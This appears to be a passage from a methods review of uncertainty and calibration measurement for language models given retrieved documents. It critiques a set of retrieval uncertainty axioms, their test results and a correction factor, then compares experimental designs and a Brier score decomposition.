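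The table lists the axioms and, as an example, how often Llama 2 7B followed them on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure people and things. The uncertainty score is semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ widely in meaning. A search program supplied the documents.

| Axiom | Answer | Document | Required change in uncertainty | Cases that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
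| 1 | Stays the same | Supports the answer | Falls | 72% |
| 2 | Stays the same | Contradicts the answer | Rises | 32% |
| 3 | Changes | Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Falls | 94% |
| 4 | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rises | 29% |
| 5 | Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stays about the same | Not reported |

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. No score satisfied all five axioms. Most failures involved axioms 2 and 4, because uncertainty usually fell when a document was present, even when the model kept or adopted a wrong answer.

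Some of these failures may not be errors. In the main version of the test, the researchers classified a case under axiom 2 whenever the model gave the same wrong answer with and without the document. They did not check whether the document contradicted that answer, and a search result may not mention the subject. A second version used a program to judge how the document related to the answer, but counted neutral documents as supporting ones. An irrelevant document could therefore count as evidence for the answer.

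Axioms 3 and 4 rest on the premise that a correct answer always has lower uncertainty than a wrong one. This can hold on average but not for every question. A well-calibrated model will sometimes be right at 60% confidence and wrong at 80%.

Only axiom 5 concerns irrelevant text, and it applies only when the answer stays the same. None of the axioms compares a gold document alone with the same document plus irrelevant ones. The restriction to unchanged answers matters, as the results for semantic entropy with one randomly chosen document show:

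| Model and questions | All questions, without and with the document | Unchanged answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 5.40, 5.09 | 5.25, 5.47 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 4.39, 4.48 | 3.86, 4.16 |
| Llama 2, PopQA | 4.86, 4.37 | 3.90, 4.32 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 5.61, 4.37 | 5.45, 4.96 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.29, 4.27 | 3.57, 3.89 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 5.66, 3.73 | 3.98, 4.02 |

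The random document lowered uncertainty in five of the six rows over all questions, but raised it in five of the six when the answer stayed the same. The overall drop for Llama 2 on PopQA must therefore come from questions on which its answer changed. Studies that reported only one of these columns could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

The prompts also differed in their instructions. The prompt without a document had only an instruction to answer the question, while the one with a document required the model to respond in at most ten tokens, using the document or its own memory. Kim and Kang found that asking for a short answer can raise token scores sharply, so the length limit could explain some of the lower uncertainty. Using the longer prompt in both conditions, with the document slot empty in one, would rule out this explanation.

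The test of axiom 5 also shows why equivalence tests are necessary. A score passed if its change was not statistically significant. On PopQA, one of Mistral's scores passed after rising from 0.059 to 0.362, while one of Llama 2's failed after rising from 0.897 to 0.909. An equivalence test with a stated margin could have avoided both results.

Soudani and colleagues used the axioms to design a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor:

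factor = 1.20 − (0.05 × E + 0.05 × S₁ + 0.90 × S₂)

Here E measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, S₁ measures how strongly the document supports the model's answer without the document, and S₂ measures how strongly it supports the model's answer with the document. All three run from 0 to 1. If the document fully supports an unchanged answer, the factor is 0.20, so uncertainty falls by 80%. When a fact-checking model supplied the support scores, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 on PopQA rose from 0.638 to 0.725.

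For an irrelevant document and an unchanged answer, however, E is 1 and both support scores should be close to 0. The factor is then 1.15, so the correction raises uncertainty by 15%. Axiom 5 requires no change in this case, so the corrected score violates it unless the raw score fell by a similar amount. Soudani and colleagues did not test the corrected scores on axiom 5, because their search programs mostly returned relevant documents.

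### Natural questions, invented entities and exact posteriors

The choice of questions determines which conclusions an experiment can support.

| Material | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural questions | Whether confidence matches accuracy on real topics, and whether added text changes either | How much the model already knew, or the exact value of each document |
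| Invented entities | How much confidence the documents alone produce | Calibration, unless the experimenter controls how often claims are true |
| Hints of stated accuracy | How far confidence should move | Whether the confidence before the hint was right |
| Worlds with an exact posterior | The direction and size of every error | Whether a model can recognize shared sources in ordinary text |

Natural questions are the most realistic and the hardest to control. In Soudani and colleagues' experiment, as is typical, a model may have answered from memory, from the document or from both.

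Asking models about invented entities rules out memory as an explanation for their answers. But when models can't tell true claims from false ones, as in Metales and colleagues' experiment, their accuracy depends on what share of the claims the experimenters made true. A calibration gap would therefore reflect that choice as much as the model's behavior.

Experimenters can fix this by setting each report's error rate and stating it in the prompt. If the prompt also states what share of the claims is true and which reports are copies, every claim has an exact posterior probability.

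Hints of stated accuracy offer a compromise for natural questions. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models hints from sources with a declared accuracy on four-option questions. If a source is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options, its hint has a likelihood ratio of r divided by (1 − r) / 3. The correct change in log-odds is therefore:

change = ln( 3r / (1 − r) )

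At 25% accuracy, the source is no better than chance, so the change should be zero regardless of the model's prior. Both models tested, one Qwen and one Gemma, still moved toward the hinted answer. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the change by 5.9, but the increase was only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. An experiment that used only accurate sources would not have shown that the models also follow uninformative hints.

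Worlds with an exact posterior also separate a model's errors from bad luck. Let b be the exact posterior, q the model's answer and y the outcome. The expected Brier score is:

E[(q − y)²] = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first term is the uncertainty that even a perfect reasoner would face, and the second is the model's error. If the exact posterior is 0.74 and the model answers 0.87, the first term is 0.192 and the second is 0.017. On a natural question, researchers can observe only the total, so a 13-point error is easy to miss.

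Shao and colleagues use this formula to compare two prompts that contain the same evidence, so the first term cancels. It also cancels when the added context is non-diagnostic, because such context leaves the exact posterior unchanged. Researchers can therefore measure the harm from this context on natural questions without knowing the posterior. They hold the answer fixed and calculate how much its Brier score rises after the text is added. If the answers are right 72% of the time and copies raise the model's confidence in them from 0.80 to 0.90, the Brier score should rise by 0.18² − 0.08², or 0.026. Individual outcomes make this estimate noisy, but its standard error with 500 questions is about 0.004 if every answer has the same confidence and the same chance of being right.
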